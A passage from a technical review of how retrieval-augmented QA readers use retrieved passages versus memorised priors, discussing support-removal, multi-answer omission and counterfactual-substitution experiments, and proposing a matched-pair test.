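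How much a reader loses also depends on its training. In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) trained three versions of a medical search agent based on Qwen2.5-7B, then replaced the evidence each version had retrieved with text retrieved for other questions.

| Training | Accuracy with own evidence | Accuracy with irrelevant evidence | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of good examples | 69.64% | 61.25% | 8.39 |
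| Plus reward for correct answers | 74.56% | 69.38% | 5.18 |
| Plus reward for correct answers backed by evidence | 75.12% | 58.50% | 16.62 |

The last two versions are almost equally accurate with their own evidence, but without it one loses three times as much accuracy as the other. Chen and colleagues conclude that the version rewarded only for correct answers largely ignores what it retrieves. The experiment shows only that this version seldom needs what it retrieves to answer correctly. Some of the 16.62 points may be lost because the model has learned to hold back from answering when its evidence is poor, like Fasolino's.

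### Removing the supporting passages

Support removal leaves the rest of the input in place, so it comes closest to isolating the effect of the evidence. The fullest recent example is *Evidence Interfaces Shape How Retrieval-Augmented Readers Use Support* (Liao, Deng and Ren, 2026). It uses three datasets of multi-hop questions, which require facts from more than one passage: HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. Each question comes with a fixed pool of passages, about ten in the first two datasets and up to 20 in MuSiQue. Annotators marked the passages in the chain of support, and the others serve as distractors.

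Liao and colleagues presented each pool in several forms:

- Raw context: every passage, in the dataset's order.
- Top five: the five passages that a reranker scored highest.
- Support-first: every passage, with the supporting ones moved to the front.
- Oracle support: only the supporting text.

A reader trained on one form may do badly on another only because the new form is unfamiliar. Each form therefore had its own reader, trained on the same 4,000 questions per dataset. Every reader was built on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, with the model's original weights frozen and only a small set of added weights (an adapter) trained for the task.

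After training, they removed the supporting passages from the test inputs. As a control, they removed distractors of about the same length instead. The table gives F1 for the readers trained on raw context. The last row comes from readers trained and tested on the question alone, with 2,000 training examples.

| | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 with raw context | 0.780 | 0.782 | 0.581 |
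| F1 without support | 0.244 | 0.296 | 0.093 |
| Loss from removing support | 0.535 | 0.487 | 0.487 |
| Loss from removing distractors | −0.006 | −0.019 | −0.044 |
| F1 from question alone | 0.280 | 0.315 | 0.144 |

Removing distractors helped slightly and never changed F1 by more than 0.063 in any form of this control, so the large losses cannot come from shortening the input or disturbing its layout. Without the supporting passages, the readers did about as well as readers that never saw a passage, or a little worse. Most of their correct answers therefore depended on those passages, and the rest were roughly what the prior could produce. Not all of the remaining correct answers reflect knowledge, because a question such as "Which film came out earlier, *Moscow Chill* or *Khote Sikkey*?" names both possible answers, and a blind guess is right half the time.

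Liao and colleagues also measured the probability of the gold answer before and after removing the evidence. On HotpotQA with raw context, its average log-probability per token fell by 2.06, which makes each token about eight times less likely on average. The factor was about three on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 11 on MuSiQue. This drop is the same log ratio as before, except that the comparison input still contains the distractors.

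A large drop in performance shows that the reader needed something in the removed passages, but not that it used the evidence in them. Removing a supporting passage usually removes the answer's text too, so a reader that only copied a likely-looking name would also fail. The distractor control doesn't address this, because distractors seldom contain the answer. A stricter test would remove the support but keep the answer in the input, in a sentence that doesn't support it.

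The support-first readers had apparently learned largely to look near the front of the context, like the BERT models that Ko and colleagues trained on answers from first sentences. When Liao and colleagues gave them the same passages in the raw order, F1 fell from 0.806 to 0.659 on HotpotQA and from 0.651 to 0.296 on MuSiQue. These readers also lost the most when the supporting passages were removed, 0.615 F1 on HotpotQA against 0.535 for raw context, but given their sensitivity to order, the larger loss may not mean that they relied most on the evidence.

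A small loss is also ambiguous, because the prior may be strong enough to produce the answer alone, or another passage that the annotators missed may support it. Several passages retrieved from Wikipedia often state the same fact, and all of them must be removed. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) argues that removing the annotators' evidence cannot show whether a model used that evidence for its decision. It proposes removing the evidence that the model itself selected, over several rounds, and checking whether the verdict changes. This addresses the difference between the annotators' evidence and the model's, provided the model selects the passages it actually used.

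Testers can adapt the method to questions with several gold answers by removing the support for just one of them, and to search agents by blocking the supporting documents from the search results.

### Missing evidence and unused evidence

When a reader fails on retrieved passages, the retriever may have missed something or the reader may have failed to use what was there. Liao and colleagues separate the two with complete-support recall, the share of questions for which the top k passages include *every* supporting passage:

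CSR@k = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[Sᵢ ⊆ Eᵢ]

Here N is the number of questions, Sᵢ is the set of supporting passages for question i, and Eᵢ is the set of k passages that the reader receives. The bracket equals 1 if Eᵢ contains all of Sᵢ and 0 otherwise. If Eᵢ contains only one of a question's two supporting passages, the question scores 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it half a point.

The next table shows this for 1,000 questions per dataset. The F1 gaps are between readers trained and tested on the top five passages and readers trained and tested on raw context.

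| | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of support in top five | 97.4% | 82.4% | 65.1% |
| Complete-support recall at five | 94.8% | 59.7% | 31.3% |
| F1 gap, all questions | −0.019 | −0.104 | −0.132 |
| F1 gap, support complete | +0.002 | +0.014 | +0.065 |
| F1 gap, support incomplete | −0.408 | −0.280 | −0.222 |

On MuSiQue, the overall gap of −0.132 would suggest that the reader copes badly with a short list of passages. In fact it does better with five passages than with the whole pool, as long as the five include all the support. They do so for fewer than a third of the questions, and the losses on the rest outweigh the gains. (The recall figures do not rank the datasets by difficulty, because the HotpotQA reranker had training on support labels and the one for the other two did not.)

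Liao and colleagues then edited the five passages without retraining the reader. When supporting passages were missing, they added them in place of distractors, and F1 rose by 0.284 to 0.415. When all the supporting passages were present, they replaced one with a distractor of similar length, and F1 fell by 0.269 to 0.406. These swaps keep the number of passages fixed, so they are a cleaner test than deletion. Llama 3.1 8B gave similar results with smaller effects.

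Better retrieval closed most of the gap. After training on support labels, the reranker raised complete-support recall from 59.7% to 95.9% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and from 31.3% to 68.8% on MuSiQue. The matching readers did at least as well with five passages as with raw context.

Readers can also fail to use evidence that is in the context. One HotpotQA question asks for the lead character in *Get Smart*, a 1960s sitcom that also featured an actress born in 1933. The raw context includes both supporting passages, but they are far apart, and the reader answered "Agent 99", another character from the series. When the two passages came first, the matching reader correctly answered "Maxwell Smart". Across MuSiQue questions with complete support in the top five, the support-first readers scored 0.085 F1 higher than those with raw context. Some of that gain may come from the easier position, but readers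 without an adapter also did better with support first on all three datasets.

The reader sometimes answered correctly with incomplete support, scoring 0.505 F1 on the 403 2WikiMultiHopQA questions with part of the chain missing. Some of these answers may rest on support that the annotators overlooked, and others on one real fact and a guess. A high F1 on such questions is a warning that the reader can reach an answer without the whole chain.

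Complete-support recall has limits too. It depends on complete annotations, and it checks which passages the system selected, not what fits into the prompt. For 140 of 1,000 MuSiQue questions, the raw context was too long and its end was cut off, and the full supporting text could be confirmed as still present in only 91 of those. The figures also come from small, closed pools that always contain the right passages, whereas an open search over millions of passages could miss them.

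### Small models with the answer in front of them

Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion. The study tested SmolLM2 (360 million parameters) and Qwen2.5 (1.5, 3 and 7 billion) on questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. The models had no extra training for the task and ran in a compressed 4-bit form. A question counted as "known" if the model gave the exact answer closed-book. The models then received retrieved passages, or an "oracle" input with an answer-containing passage at the top. The oracle results cover the 756 questions for which the collection had such a passage.

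| Model size | Known questions | Exact match, unknown, retrieved | Exact match, unknown, oracle | Exact match, known, retrieved | Exact match, known, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360M | 1.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1.5B | 9.0% | 4.6% | 10.0% | 36.0% | 43.0% |
| 3B | 13.6% | 6.2% | 12.8% | 46.4% | 54.4% |
| 7B | 18.5% | 8.0% | 14.6% | 48.8% | 58.4% |

Even with the answer in its input, the 7B model got only 14.6% of the unknown questions right, and it lost 41.6% of the answers it had given correctly without help. Overall, the oracle passage improved its score by about four points, while ordinary retrieval lowered it by about three. (The smallest model knew only 11 questions, so its last two figures mean little.)

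Pandey sorted the failures with automatic rules. Of the 7B model's failures, 61% were text with no meaningful overlap with the passage, and 24% were refusals. Prompts that made the passages optional did not help much. On 200 questions, the 3B model scored 12.5% when told to use the passages only if they were useful, compared with 12.0% under the usual instruction and 19.5% with no passages.

These numbers probably exaggerate the problem. A model's known questions are the ones it answers correctly closed-book, so any change to the prompt can only lower its score from 100%, and some of the loss may have nothing to do with the passages. Passages also tend to prompt longer answers, which fail exact match. Counting partial and wordy answers as correct would raise the 7B model's score on unknown questions from 14.6% to about 21%.

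The oracle passages are weak too, since they only have to contain the answer's text. A model that says it cannot tell from the context who wrote the music for *Phantom of the Opera* may be right if the passage merely mentions Andrew Lloyd Webber. But Pandey found almost no change after dropping the 15% of oracle passages that scored lowest. The 7B model also did slightly better on HotpotQA (16.9%) than on Natural Questions (12.5%), even though a single passage should be least adequate for HotpotQA's multi-hop questions. So poor passages probably aren't the whole explanation.

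Pandey's results and those of Liao and colleagues can both be right, because they measure different things. Liao and colleagues measured how much readers trained to answer from passages lost without support, whereas Pandey measured how much general models gained from a passage on questions they had already failed. The 14B reader without its adapter is an intermediate case. It scores 0.630 F1 on raw HotpotQA context and 0.353 on MuSiQue, and training raises these scores to 0.780 and 0.581. Adaptation therefore helps considerably, but an unadapted model can still make good use of passages.

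Size alone doesn't explain the low scores either. Zhou and colleagues gave four unadapted models with 7 to 9 billion parameters a passage that supports the answer, and the models scored about 75% to 85% on TriviaQA. Those scores include questions the models could answer from memory, so they aren't directly comparable with 14.6%. Pandey also ran Llama 3.1 8B without the 4-bit compression and found that retrieval lowered its exact match from 24.0% to at most 17.5%. That test used only ordinary retrieved passages, most of which lacked the answer. Testing the same uncompressed models with supporting passages, on questions they fail closed-book, would show how much of the failure is due to the models themselves.

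## Comparing the evidence behind predicted and missed answers

Support removal shows whether a reader needed its passages, but not why a reader with evidence for two answers gives only one. Questions with several valid answers make it possible to study this by comparing the evidence for the predicted and missed answers. If the missed answer had weaker evidence, that difference may explain the omission. If its evidence was just as good, something else caused the omission, and the answer prior is an obvious candidate.

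### One question, several right answers

Shao and Huang give the example "When did You Don't Know Jack come out?" A video game of that name came out in 1995, a television film in 2010, and a Facebook version of the game in 2012. If the reader's input has a passage on each and the reader outputs only "1995", then 1995 is a predicted answer, and 2010 and 2012 are missed answers.

Answers to different questions are hard to compare because the questions may differ in wording, difficulty and retrieval quality. Here the reader, the question and the input are the same for all three answers. The answers can still differ in the evidence for them, its place in the input, and how likely each answer was before the reader saw any passage.

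The log ratio can separate the prior from the effect of the passages. For a predicted answer A and a missed answer B,

log [p(A|q,D) / p(B|q,D)] = log [p(A|q) / p(B|q)] + (log ratio of A − log ratio of B)

The left side is A's final lead over B. The first term on the right is A's lead from the question alone, and the bracket is how much the passages changed it. In the invented example from the first section, A rose from 0.60 to 0.66 and B from 0.05 to 0.30. A's final lead is about 0.8, with 2.5 from the prior and −1.7 from the passages.

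When only one of A and B can be right, a reader can reasonably give the prior some weight in choosing between them. But if both are right and the user wants all the answers, the reader should give both, whatever their priors.

### The error analysis in AmbigQA

*AmbigQA* (Min et al., 2020) introduced the first large dataset of this kind. Crowdworkers searched Wikipedia for every plausible answer to 14,042 questions from Natural Questions. More than half of the development and test questions had more than one. Some questions use a name that two people share, such as the American football players Clay Matthews Jr. and Clay Matthews III. More often the event is ambiguous, as with a couple in *Grey's Anatomy* who marry informally in season 5 and legally in season 7.

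People also find it hard to list every answer. When two workers answered the same question, their lists had an average F1 overlap of only 60.8%. For the development and test sets, a third worker therefore checked the lists and, where the lists differed, combined the valid answers.

The model retrieved 100 passages, reranked them and gave the top ones, up to 1,024 tokens, to a generative reader, which wrote its answers one after another. On questions with several gold answers, the best version reached a precision of 49.6% but a recall of only 25.3%.

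Min and colleagues examined 50 of the model's outputs by hand. In 20 cases the model gave only some of the gold answers, and in 15 of those it gave just one. They judged that answer arguably the most likely in four cases. If someone asks who "did" a song, for instance, a well-known performer is a more natural answer than a little-known songwriter. In the other 11 cases, they found it hard to argue for one answer over another. When asked who played Kelly on *The Drew Carey Show*, the model answered only "Brett Butler", although four actresses had each played a different character with that name.

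This is weak evidence that the model does not favour likely answers. "Likeliest" is a human judgement about what the question probably means, and the model's own p(a|q) may rank the answers differently. With only 15 cases, the true share could be from about 8% to 55%. The analysis also doesn't check whether the evidence for the missing answers was in the input. A limit of 1,024 tokens leaves room for fewer than ten passages of 100 words, so the reader may not have received some of that evidence.

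### Counting the passages behind each answer

Shao and Huang avoided this last problem by counting only gold answers that were in the reader's input. On AmbigQA's 2,002 development questions, they ran their rerank-then-read pipeline, described earlier, which keeps ten of 100 retrieved passages. They used an "oracle" reranker, which had access to the gold answers. It put all passages that contained a gold answer ahead of those that did not and sorted each group by retrieval score. The reader was a fusion-in-decoder model based on T5-3b, which has about 3 billion parameters, and it generated all its answers in one sequence.

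Even with the oracle, the system's F1 was 48.4%, about the same as the 48.5% of the leading pipeline of the time, which had a reader of the same size and a reranker without access to the answers. The system's reader therefore probably makes mistakes typical of such pipelines.

The inputs contained 3,670 gold answers, and the reader predicted 1,554 (42%) of them. On average, the inputs contained 1.8 gold answers per question, and the reader predicted 0.8 of them.

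Shao and Huang then counted answer-containing passages for the questions with several gold answers. On average, a predicted answer had 5.08 such passages in the input, and a missed answer had 3.13. The retriever had found more passages for the missed answers, but the reranker left many of them out because all the answers to a question had to share ten places. Some predicted answers had very few passages, so the reader did not require a fixed number of passages to predict an answer.

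One explanation for the difference is that the reader followed the evidence, since correct answers tend to be repeated more, as Wang and colleagues noticed. But a reader that followed its prior would show a similar difference in passage counts, because popular subjects fill more of both Wikipedia and the text that language models train on. For example, if the 1995 video game is much better known than its Facebook version, it will probably have both more passages and a higher prior.

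### Removing a predicted answer's passages

To see whether one answer's passages affected another answer, Shao and Huang changed the input:

1. They selected questions for which the reader had missed a gold answer in its input and had predicted another gold answer whose passages contained no other gold answer. There were 179 such questions.
2. They removed some or all of the passages containing the predicted answer, and kept every passage that contained any other gold answer.
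3. They filled the empty places with the highest-ranked passages that contained no gold answer, so the reader still received ten.
4. They ran the reader again and counted a success if it now gave an answer it had missed before.

For *You Don't Know Jack*, this could mean removing passages about the 1995 game and checking whether "2012" appears in the output.

They recovered a missed answer for 78 of the 179 questions (43.6%). The reader's predictions were most fragile when its input covered many different answers.

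In each success, the reader already had the passages for the recovered answer and could produce that answer from them, but whether it did depended on passages about something else. Shao and Huang call this a "pathological" dependency, because a game's release in 1995 has no bearing on whether a Facebook version came out in 2012. The selection rules limit how far the figure generalises, because they require each predicted answer's passages to be separate from those of the other answers, and only a minority of the questions with several answers met this condition.

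### Why one answer can displace another

A reader that writes its answers as a list produces each one after the last, so the probability of A followed by B is

p(A, then B|q,D) = p(A|q,D) × p(B|A,q,D)

If the reader usually stops after one answer, the missed answer B can appear only if the reader writes it first, in place of A. Removing A's passages makes this possible, so B can appear even if its prior is no lower than A's.

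A reader can learn from its training data to stop before it has listed every answer. In AmbigQA's training set, 53% of the questions have a single gold answer. Only one worker annotated each of these questions, so some lists are incomplete, and training penalises a reader for giving valid answers that they omit. The reader that Min and colleagues used had also trained on the original Natural Questions, where one answer is normally enough. Its outputs averaged 3.0 tokens, while the gold lists averaged 6.7.

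Lee, Ye and Choi (2024) found in *AmbigDocs* that language models can leave out answers even when each is easy to find on its own. Each of their 36,098 questions contains a name shared by several people, places or things, and each gold document covers one of them. They scored each model on whether it gave each answer with the full name it belongs to. Five models scored between 0.23 and 0.47 out of 1 with up to five gold documents in the prompt, and between 0.70 and 0.80 with one gold document at a time.

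One question was when Senator Grundy served in the United States Senate. GPT-3.5 gave the dates for Felix Grundy (1829 to 1838) but left out Joseph R. Grundy (1929 to 1930), though its prompt included documents about both men. GPT-4 gave the dates for both. With two examples of complete answers added to the prompt, GPT-4's overall score rose from 0.47 to 0.65, so it had probably left out many answers because it did not infer that the user wanted a full list.

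GPT-3.5 and the larger of two Llama models did worse than some smaller models. Lee, Ye and Choi suggest that greater parametric knowledge might bias a model towards particular answers, but they did not test this.

A task outside question answering shows a similar gap between listing and recognising. *Generation or Judgement?* (2026) tests language models on matching emotions in a conversation with their causes. In one setting, a model asked to list all the pairs at once found 451 correct ones and missed 1,464. When it judged pairs individually, it recognised 1,097 of the missed pairs. Some of this gain could come from a more lenient standard, since a model that accepts more pairs will also accept more correct ones.

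The removal experiment alone therefore can't identify the cause of a missed answer. Four explanations predict that the answer will sometimes return, but their other predictions differ.

| Why the reader omitted B | Does B return when A's passages are gone? | Does B return when unrelated passages are gone? | Closed-book probabilities when the evidence is equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A had a higher prior | Often, unless the reader still gives A from memory | Rarely | A usually higher |
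| A had better evidence | Often | Rarely | No consistent difference |
| The reader stops after one answer | Often | Rarely | No consistent difference |
| The output is unstable | Sometimes | About as often | No consistent difference |

More than one of these explanations can be true of the same reader. For example, a reader that tends to stop early will often omit answers, and its prior could determine which answer it gives first.

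Shao and Huang do not report whether the reader still gave A after A's passages were removed. If it did, A must have come from memory or a guess.

### Two meanings of "most likely"

Shao and Huang consider whether the reader compares the candidates and outputs the most likely ones. They doubt it because, in 40.0% of the successful cases, the recovered answer's passages ranked as more relevant than the removed passages. They add that Min and colleagues also found it hard to argue that predicted answers were more likely than missed ones.

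"Most likely" can mean best supported by the passages or most probable before reading them. The 40.0% is relevant only to the first meaning, because it compares the retrieval scores of two groups of passages and doesn't measure p(a|q). A reader with a strong prior for 1995 could leave out 2012 even if the passages about the Facebook game ranked higher. Such cases count against the idea that the reader picks the best-supported answer, but they are what a strong prior would produce.

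Even for the first meaning, the number is hard to interpret without a point of comparison. The share would be 0% if the reader always chose the answer with the more relevant passages, and about 50% if relevance had no connection with its choice. With 78 successes, the 95% confidence interval around 40.0% runs from about 30% to 51%. (No whole number of cases out of 78 gives exactly 40.0%, so the actual denominator may differ slightly.) The data rule out a reader that always follows retrieval scores, but they are compatible with a moderate preference for higher-scoring passages and, just barely, with no preference.

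The experiment therefore does not establish what role the answer prior plays. Determining that would require measuring the probability of each answer without passages, which Shao and Huang did not do.

### Weaknesses of the removal experiment

Retrieval score is a poor measure of support. For a question about a game's release date, a passage about the game's characters could outrank one that gives the date. Counting the passages that contain the answer is no better, because some of them don't support it. Shao and Huang looked at 25 gold answers that their alternative system had missed, and for 24% of them the passages gave no proper evidence. One question asks with whom Brooke Davis, a television character, has a baby. The passage says that she is preparing to marry Julian Baker, which is the right name but doesn't answer the question. Omitting an answer is reasonable when its support is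 this weak.

A bigger problem is that Shao and Huang counted a question as a success if removing *any* subset of the predicted answer's passages brought back a missed answer. Five passages have 31 non-empty subsets. If each removal had an independent 2% chance of bringing back a missed answer by accident, at least one would succeed for 46.5% of questions, more than the 43.6% they observed. The subsets overlap, so their effects are not independent and the true figure would be lower. It can't be calculated because Shao and Huang do not say how many subsets they tried per question.

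A control that removed the same number of passages without a gold answer, over the same number of attempts, would have shown how often missed answers return by chance. This may require a larger input, because the oracle reranker often fills most of the ten places with passages that contain the answer. Liao and colleagues used a control of this kind, removing distractors as well as supporting passages. *SELD* (2026), a study of evidence lost when software shortens a prompt, compares deleting a key sentence with a control deletion. In one of its analyses, deleting the key sentence changed answers more often than the control did for only six of ten pairs of models.

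The closest thing to a control is a similar attack on Shao and Huang's alternative system, which judges each answer separately. After the attack, that system accepted 13.0% of the answers it had previously missed. The comparison is loose because the models differ and the 13.0% is a share of answers rather than questions. Still, it suggests that accidental changes are unlikely to explain the whole 43.6%.

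Incomplete gold answers affect every number in the diagnosis. When Shao and Huang checked 25 of the alternative system's answers that had been marked wrong, 52% were gold answers in a different form and 28% were valid answers that the annotators had missed. For example, the system answered "15" to a question about the number of sports in the Winter Olympics, which counted as wrong because the gold list has "fifteen". If the original reader also worded answers differently from the gold list, it had already predicted some of the 2,116 answers it was counted as missing. The reader could also appear to recover an answer just by switching to the listed form.

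### Evidence from later models

As of December 2026, no one seems to have repeated Shao and Huang's removal experiment on a recent language model, but several studies have tested parts of the question, including the effect of the number of passages.

In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.3 70B on 200 questions that each had two correct answers. They gave the model one document supporting one answer and one to three supporting the other, all relevant and accurate. An output counted as correct only if it included both answers and nothing false. As the imbalance grew, the share of correct outputs fell by up to 8%. They attribute the fall to the model dropping the answer supported by fewer documents.

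This is better evidence on counts than the averages of 5.08 and 3.13, because the experimenters set the counts. The size of the drop suggests that counts explain only part of the problem. On the full dataset, where questions have up to three correct answers and some documents are false or irrelevant, the same model got 32.6% of outputs right.

The most direct evidence on the prior comes from an older reader. In *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022) gave a fusion-in-decoder model 100 passages and edited some of them to contain a different answer. The model tended to give the answer that matched its parametric memory when the passages disagreed, but rarely did so when they consistently supported another answer. This suggests that the prior can decide between answers when the passages conflict. However, an edited passage may still contain details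 that fit only the original answer, which would give the unedited passages an advantage unrelated to memory. Questions with several true answers avoid this problem because their passages need no editing.

Newer studies also sort their results by the model's prior knowledge. *When Abundance Conceals Weakness* (2026) gave multilingual models two competing pieces of evidence and found that accuracy was highest when the model's memory was correct in both languages. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, a false statement that contradicted a fact they might have learned in training. If a model had first committed to its own answer, it was less likely to switch when the subject was popular. Without that first answer, popularity made little difference for four of the five models.

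Both studies use questions with one correct answer, so resisting the other answer is the right response. Neither shows whether the prior makes a current reader leave out a second correct answer. Jeripity Venkata also measures popularity by Wikipedia page views, which only roughly approximate p(a|q).

### A matched-pair test for current readers

A direct test is to compare a predicted answer with a missed answer to the same question, where both have equally good evidence, and check which one the reader assigned a higher probability without passages. The procedure below combines methods from the studies above.

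**1. Choosing the questions and completing the gold answers.** AmbigQA and AmbigDocs are both suitable sources of ambiguous questions. Datasets that are supposed to have one answer per question also contain some. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) estimates that 16% of TriviaQA questions are ambiguous, based on labels from a language model. Every gold answer needs a list of its alternative forms, such as "15" and "fifteen".

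A language model can help check an answer list but is much less reliable at completing one. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models reviewed answer keys for a vocabulary task, some with two wrong entries added and some with two correct ones missing. Qwen2.5-14B caught 86.0% of the wrong entries but restored only 14.8% of the missing ones. The 72B version restored 37.5%, but it also proposed an average of 5.46 unsupported additions to error-free keys. It is therefore safer to collect candidate answers from several readers and from human searches, then have people or a model judge each one.

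**2. Balanced inputs.** The simplest design gives each answer one supporting passage and uses the same distractors for all of them. AmbigDocs already comes close to this, because each gold document covers one of the people or things that share a name. The passages should be similar in length and state their answers equally clearly. To check clarity, raters who don't know which answer the reader gave can score how well each passage answers the question.

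To control for position, the tester should run every input twice, reversing the order of the passages the second time. Pairs in which the same answer wins both times are the most informative. If the winner changes with the order, the outcome depended on position.

The prompt should state that the question may have several correct answers and ask the reader to list them all. Without that instruction, a single answer may be a sensible reply. Lee, Ye and Choi saw a gain from two examples, which suggests that the prompt should also include some examples with complete answers.

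**4. The tester pairs one predicted answer with one missed answer.** Both must have a supporting passage in the input. If a question has several possible pairs, the tester should choose one at random, because pairs from the same question are not independent. Questions where the reader gives all or none of the answers provide no pairs, but the tester should still report how many there are. A reader that omits only 2% of answers has a small problem even if its prior explains every omission.

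**5. Measuring both answers without passages.** With access to the model's probabilities, the tester can compute log p(a|q) for each answer from the same closed-book prompt. Every extra token lowers the total, so "24 April 2010" will usually score below "1995" simply because it is longer. Both answers should therefore have the same format, such as the year.

*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) compares two candidate answers in this way. Some small models in the paper almost never wrote the correct answer to certain types of question, but still gave it a higher probability than a random alternative at least half the time. Chance alone would give half, so the comparison may be uninformative for very obscure facts. Pairs with nearly equal priors are best left out, under a rule set in advance.

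If a model does not expose probabilities, the tester can estimate its priors by sampling. The tester asks the closed-book question a few hundred times, groups answers with the same meaning, and uses each group's share as its estimated prior. Staliūnaitė and colleagues group sampled answers this way to measure a model's uncertainty. Collecting many single answers is better than asking for one list, because Wang, Prasad and colleagues found that models without documents tend to give only one valid answer to an ambiguous question. Sampling also handles differences in wording, but the estimated prior is zero for any answer that never appears in the sample.

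**6. Count the pairs in which the predicted answer had the higher prior.** If the prior plays no part, this should happen about half the time. With n pairs and k such cases, the sign test gives

z = (k − n/2) / √(n/4)

Suppose the predicted answer has the higher prior in 70 of 100 pairs. Then z = (70 − 50) / 5 = 4. If the prior were irrelevant, a result at least this far from 50 in either direction would occur less than once in 10,000 tests. The 95% confidence interval for the true share of such pairs is about 60% to 78%.

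Detecting weaker effects requires more pairs. The test needs about 200 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a true share of 60%. AmbigQA's development set has roughly 1,000 questions with several answers, but strict matching could discard most of them, which is another reason to build balanced inputs.

A regression makes use of pairs that do not match exactly. It models the log odds that the reader gives A and omits B, instead of the reverse:

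log odds = β₁ × (difference in log prior) + β₂ × (difference in passage count) + β₃ × (difference in position) + β₄ × (difference in support)

Each difference is A's value minus B's, so anything that A and B share, such as the difficulty of the question, cancels out. If β₁ is 0.5, an answer with twice its rival's prior has 1.4 times the odds of being the one the reader gives. The standard errors have to allow for questions that contribute several pairs. Jeripity Venkata does something similar by grouping repeated observations of the same item.

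### What could still mislead the test

A share of 70% would show that the reader tends to give the answer to which it already assigned the higher probability, but the prior might not be the cause. Popular subjects tend to have longer and more carefully written Wikipedia articles, so their passages may be clearer in ways that raters miss.

Using two readers with different priors would remove this difficulty. The tester looks for questions on which reader X's prior favours 1995 and reader Y's favours 2012, then gives both readers the same input. If each reader tends to give the answer its prior favours and omit the other, differences in passage quality can't explain the result, because both readers had the same passages. The two readers may still differ in how they use passages, so the result is more convincing if it holds for several pairs of models.

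The tester can also repeat the removal experiment on the matched pairs, with a single planned removal per question. The tester replaces the passage supporting the predicted answer with a distractor of similar length and, in a control run, replaces one distractor with another. If the missed answer appears much more often after the supporting passage is removed than in the control run, the two answers are competing.

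## Changing the facts in the passages

Removing passages shows what a reader can do without them. It can't show which source the reader used when it had both, because memory and the passages usually agree. Counterfactual substitution makes them disagree. The tester changes a fact in the passages to a false one and checks which version the reader reports:

1. Find a value, such as a name or a year, that appears in both the reader's answer and its passages.
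2. Replace it throughout the passages with a false value of the same type.
3. Ask the question again.
4. Classify the reply. If it gives the false value, the reader followed the passages. If it gives the original value, the reader relied on memory. If it gives neither or both, the case is undecided.

The tester needs no labels for supporting passages and no access to the model's probabilities, only a second answer to each question.

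### The memorisation ratio

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) introduced this method in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. One of their questions is whom the United States fought in the First World War. The original passage stated that the country declared war on Germany on April 6, 1917. The researchers changed "Germany" to "Taiwan", but the reader model still answered "Germany", which no longer appeared in the passage.

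They trained their reader, a generative model called T5, on Natural Questions with one retrieved passage per question. At test time they gave it the gold passage, in which they had swapped the answer for a random one of the same type. They counted only questions that the reader answered correctly with the unedited passage. If p_o is the share of replies with the original answer and p_s the share with the substitute, the memorisation ratio is

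M_R = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

In one set of results on Natural Questions, the reader gave the original answer in 17% of cases and the substitute in 47%, so the ratio is 17 / (17 + 47), or 27%.

The ratio was 27.1% on new questions whose answers also occurred in the training set, but only 1.5% on those with unseen answers. It also rose with model size. On questions whose answers had appeared in training, it went from under 15% for a version with 60 million parameters to at least 50% for one with 11 billion. Extractive readers scored close to zero because they can't copy an answer that is no longer in the passage.

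The ratio leaves out replies that give neither answer, which made up the other 36% in the example above. Longpre and colleagues read 40 such replies and found that nearly half were made up. For example, given a passage edited to say that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile", the reader model translated it as "the oiled bird" instead of the correct "the crazy chicken". A few others gave the original answer in a different form and should have counted toward the ratio. The edits may have caused some of the failures, because human annotators identified the intended answer in only 82% of the edited passages, compared with 91% of the originals.

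A low ratio can also mean that the reader never knew the original answer. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out that the ratio is uninformative for questions whose original answer the model may not know. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters almost never gave the true author of a book when the prompt named a false one, but they couldn't name any of the authors without the false statement either. Longpre and colleagues' filter doesn't rule this out, because their reader was given the passage when it answered correctly. A closed-book test beforehand would rule it out.

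### Later readers and different prompts

In 2022, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment on Natural Questions with fusion-in-decoder readers, editing every passage that contained the answer. The ratio was 14.1% for a reader trained and tested with one passage, and 3.6% for a reader trained and tested with 100. The number of passages used in training seems to explain the difference, since the reader trained with 100 passages had a ratio of only 1.5% when tested with one. The top passage contains the answer for about half the questions, while the top 100 contain it for almost 90%. A reader trained with one passage therefore sees more questions without the answer in its input, which encourages it to memorize answers.

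Chen and colleagues edited only some of the passages containing the answer and found that memory matters more when passages disagree. When they edited a random half, the reader gave the original answer in 52% of cases and the substitute in 25%. On TriviaQA, the figures were 59% and 15%.

They also found that a reader can take its answer from a passage without understanding it. They kept the answer in place and changed the sentence around it, for example from "the 1995 Bills won the AFC East" to "the 1995 Bills did not win the AFC East". The reader should stop answering 1995. With negations like this one, it kept the original answer 71% of the time, even on questions where they had edited every sentence containing the answer. So when a reader repeats an edited value, we can tell where it got the value, but little about how carefully it weighed the passage.

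Recent commercial models follow false text almost every time, at least when it is the only text they are given and the prompt doesn't discourage them from relying on it. Jeripity Venkata put one false sentence before each of 450 questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer to 99.1% of them, GPT-5.5 to 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash to 97.6%. Ignorance can't explain Claude's result, because it answered 52% of the questions correctly closed-book and must have switched to the false answer on at least 98% of those.

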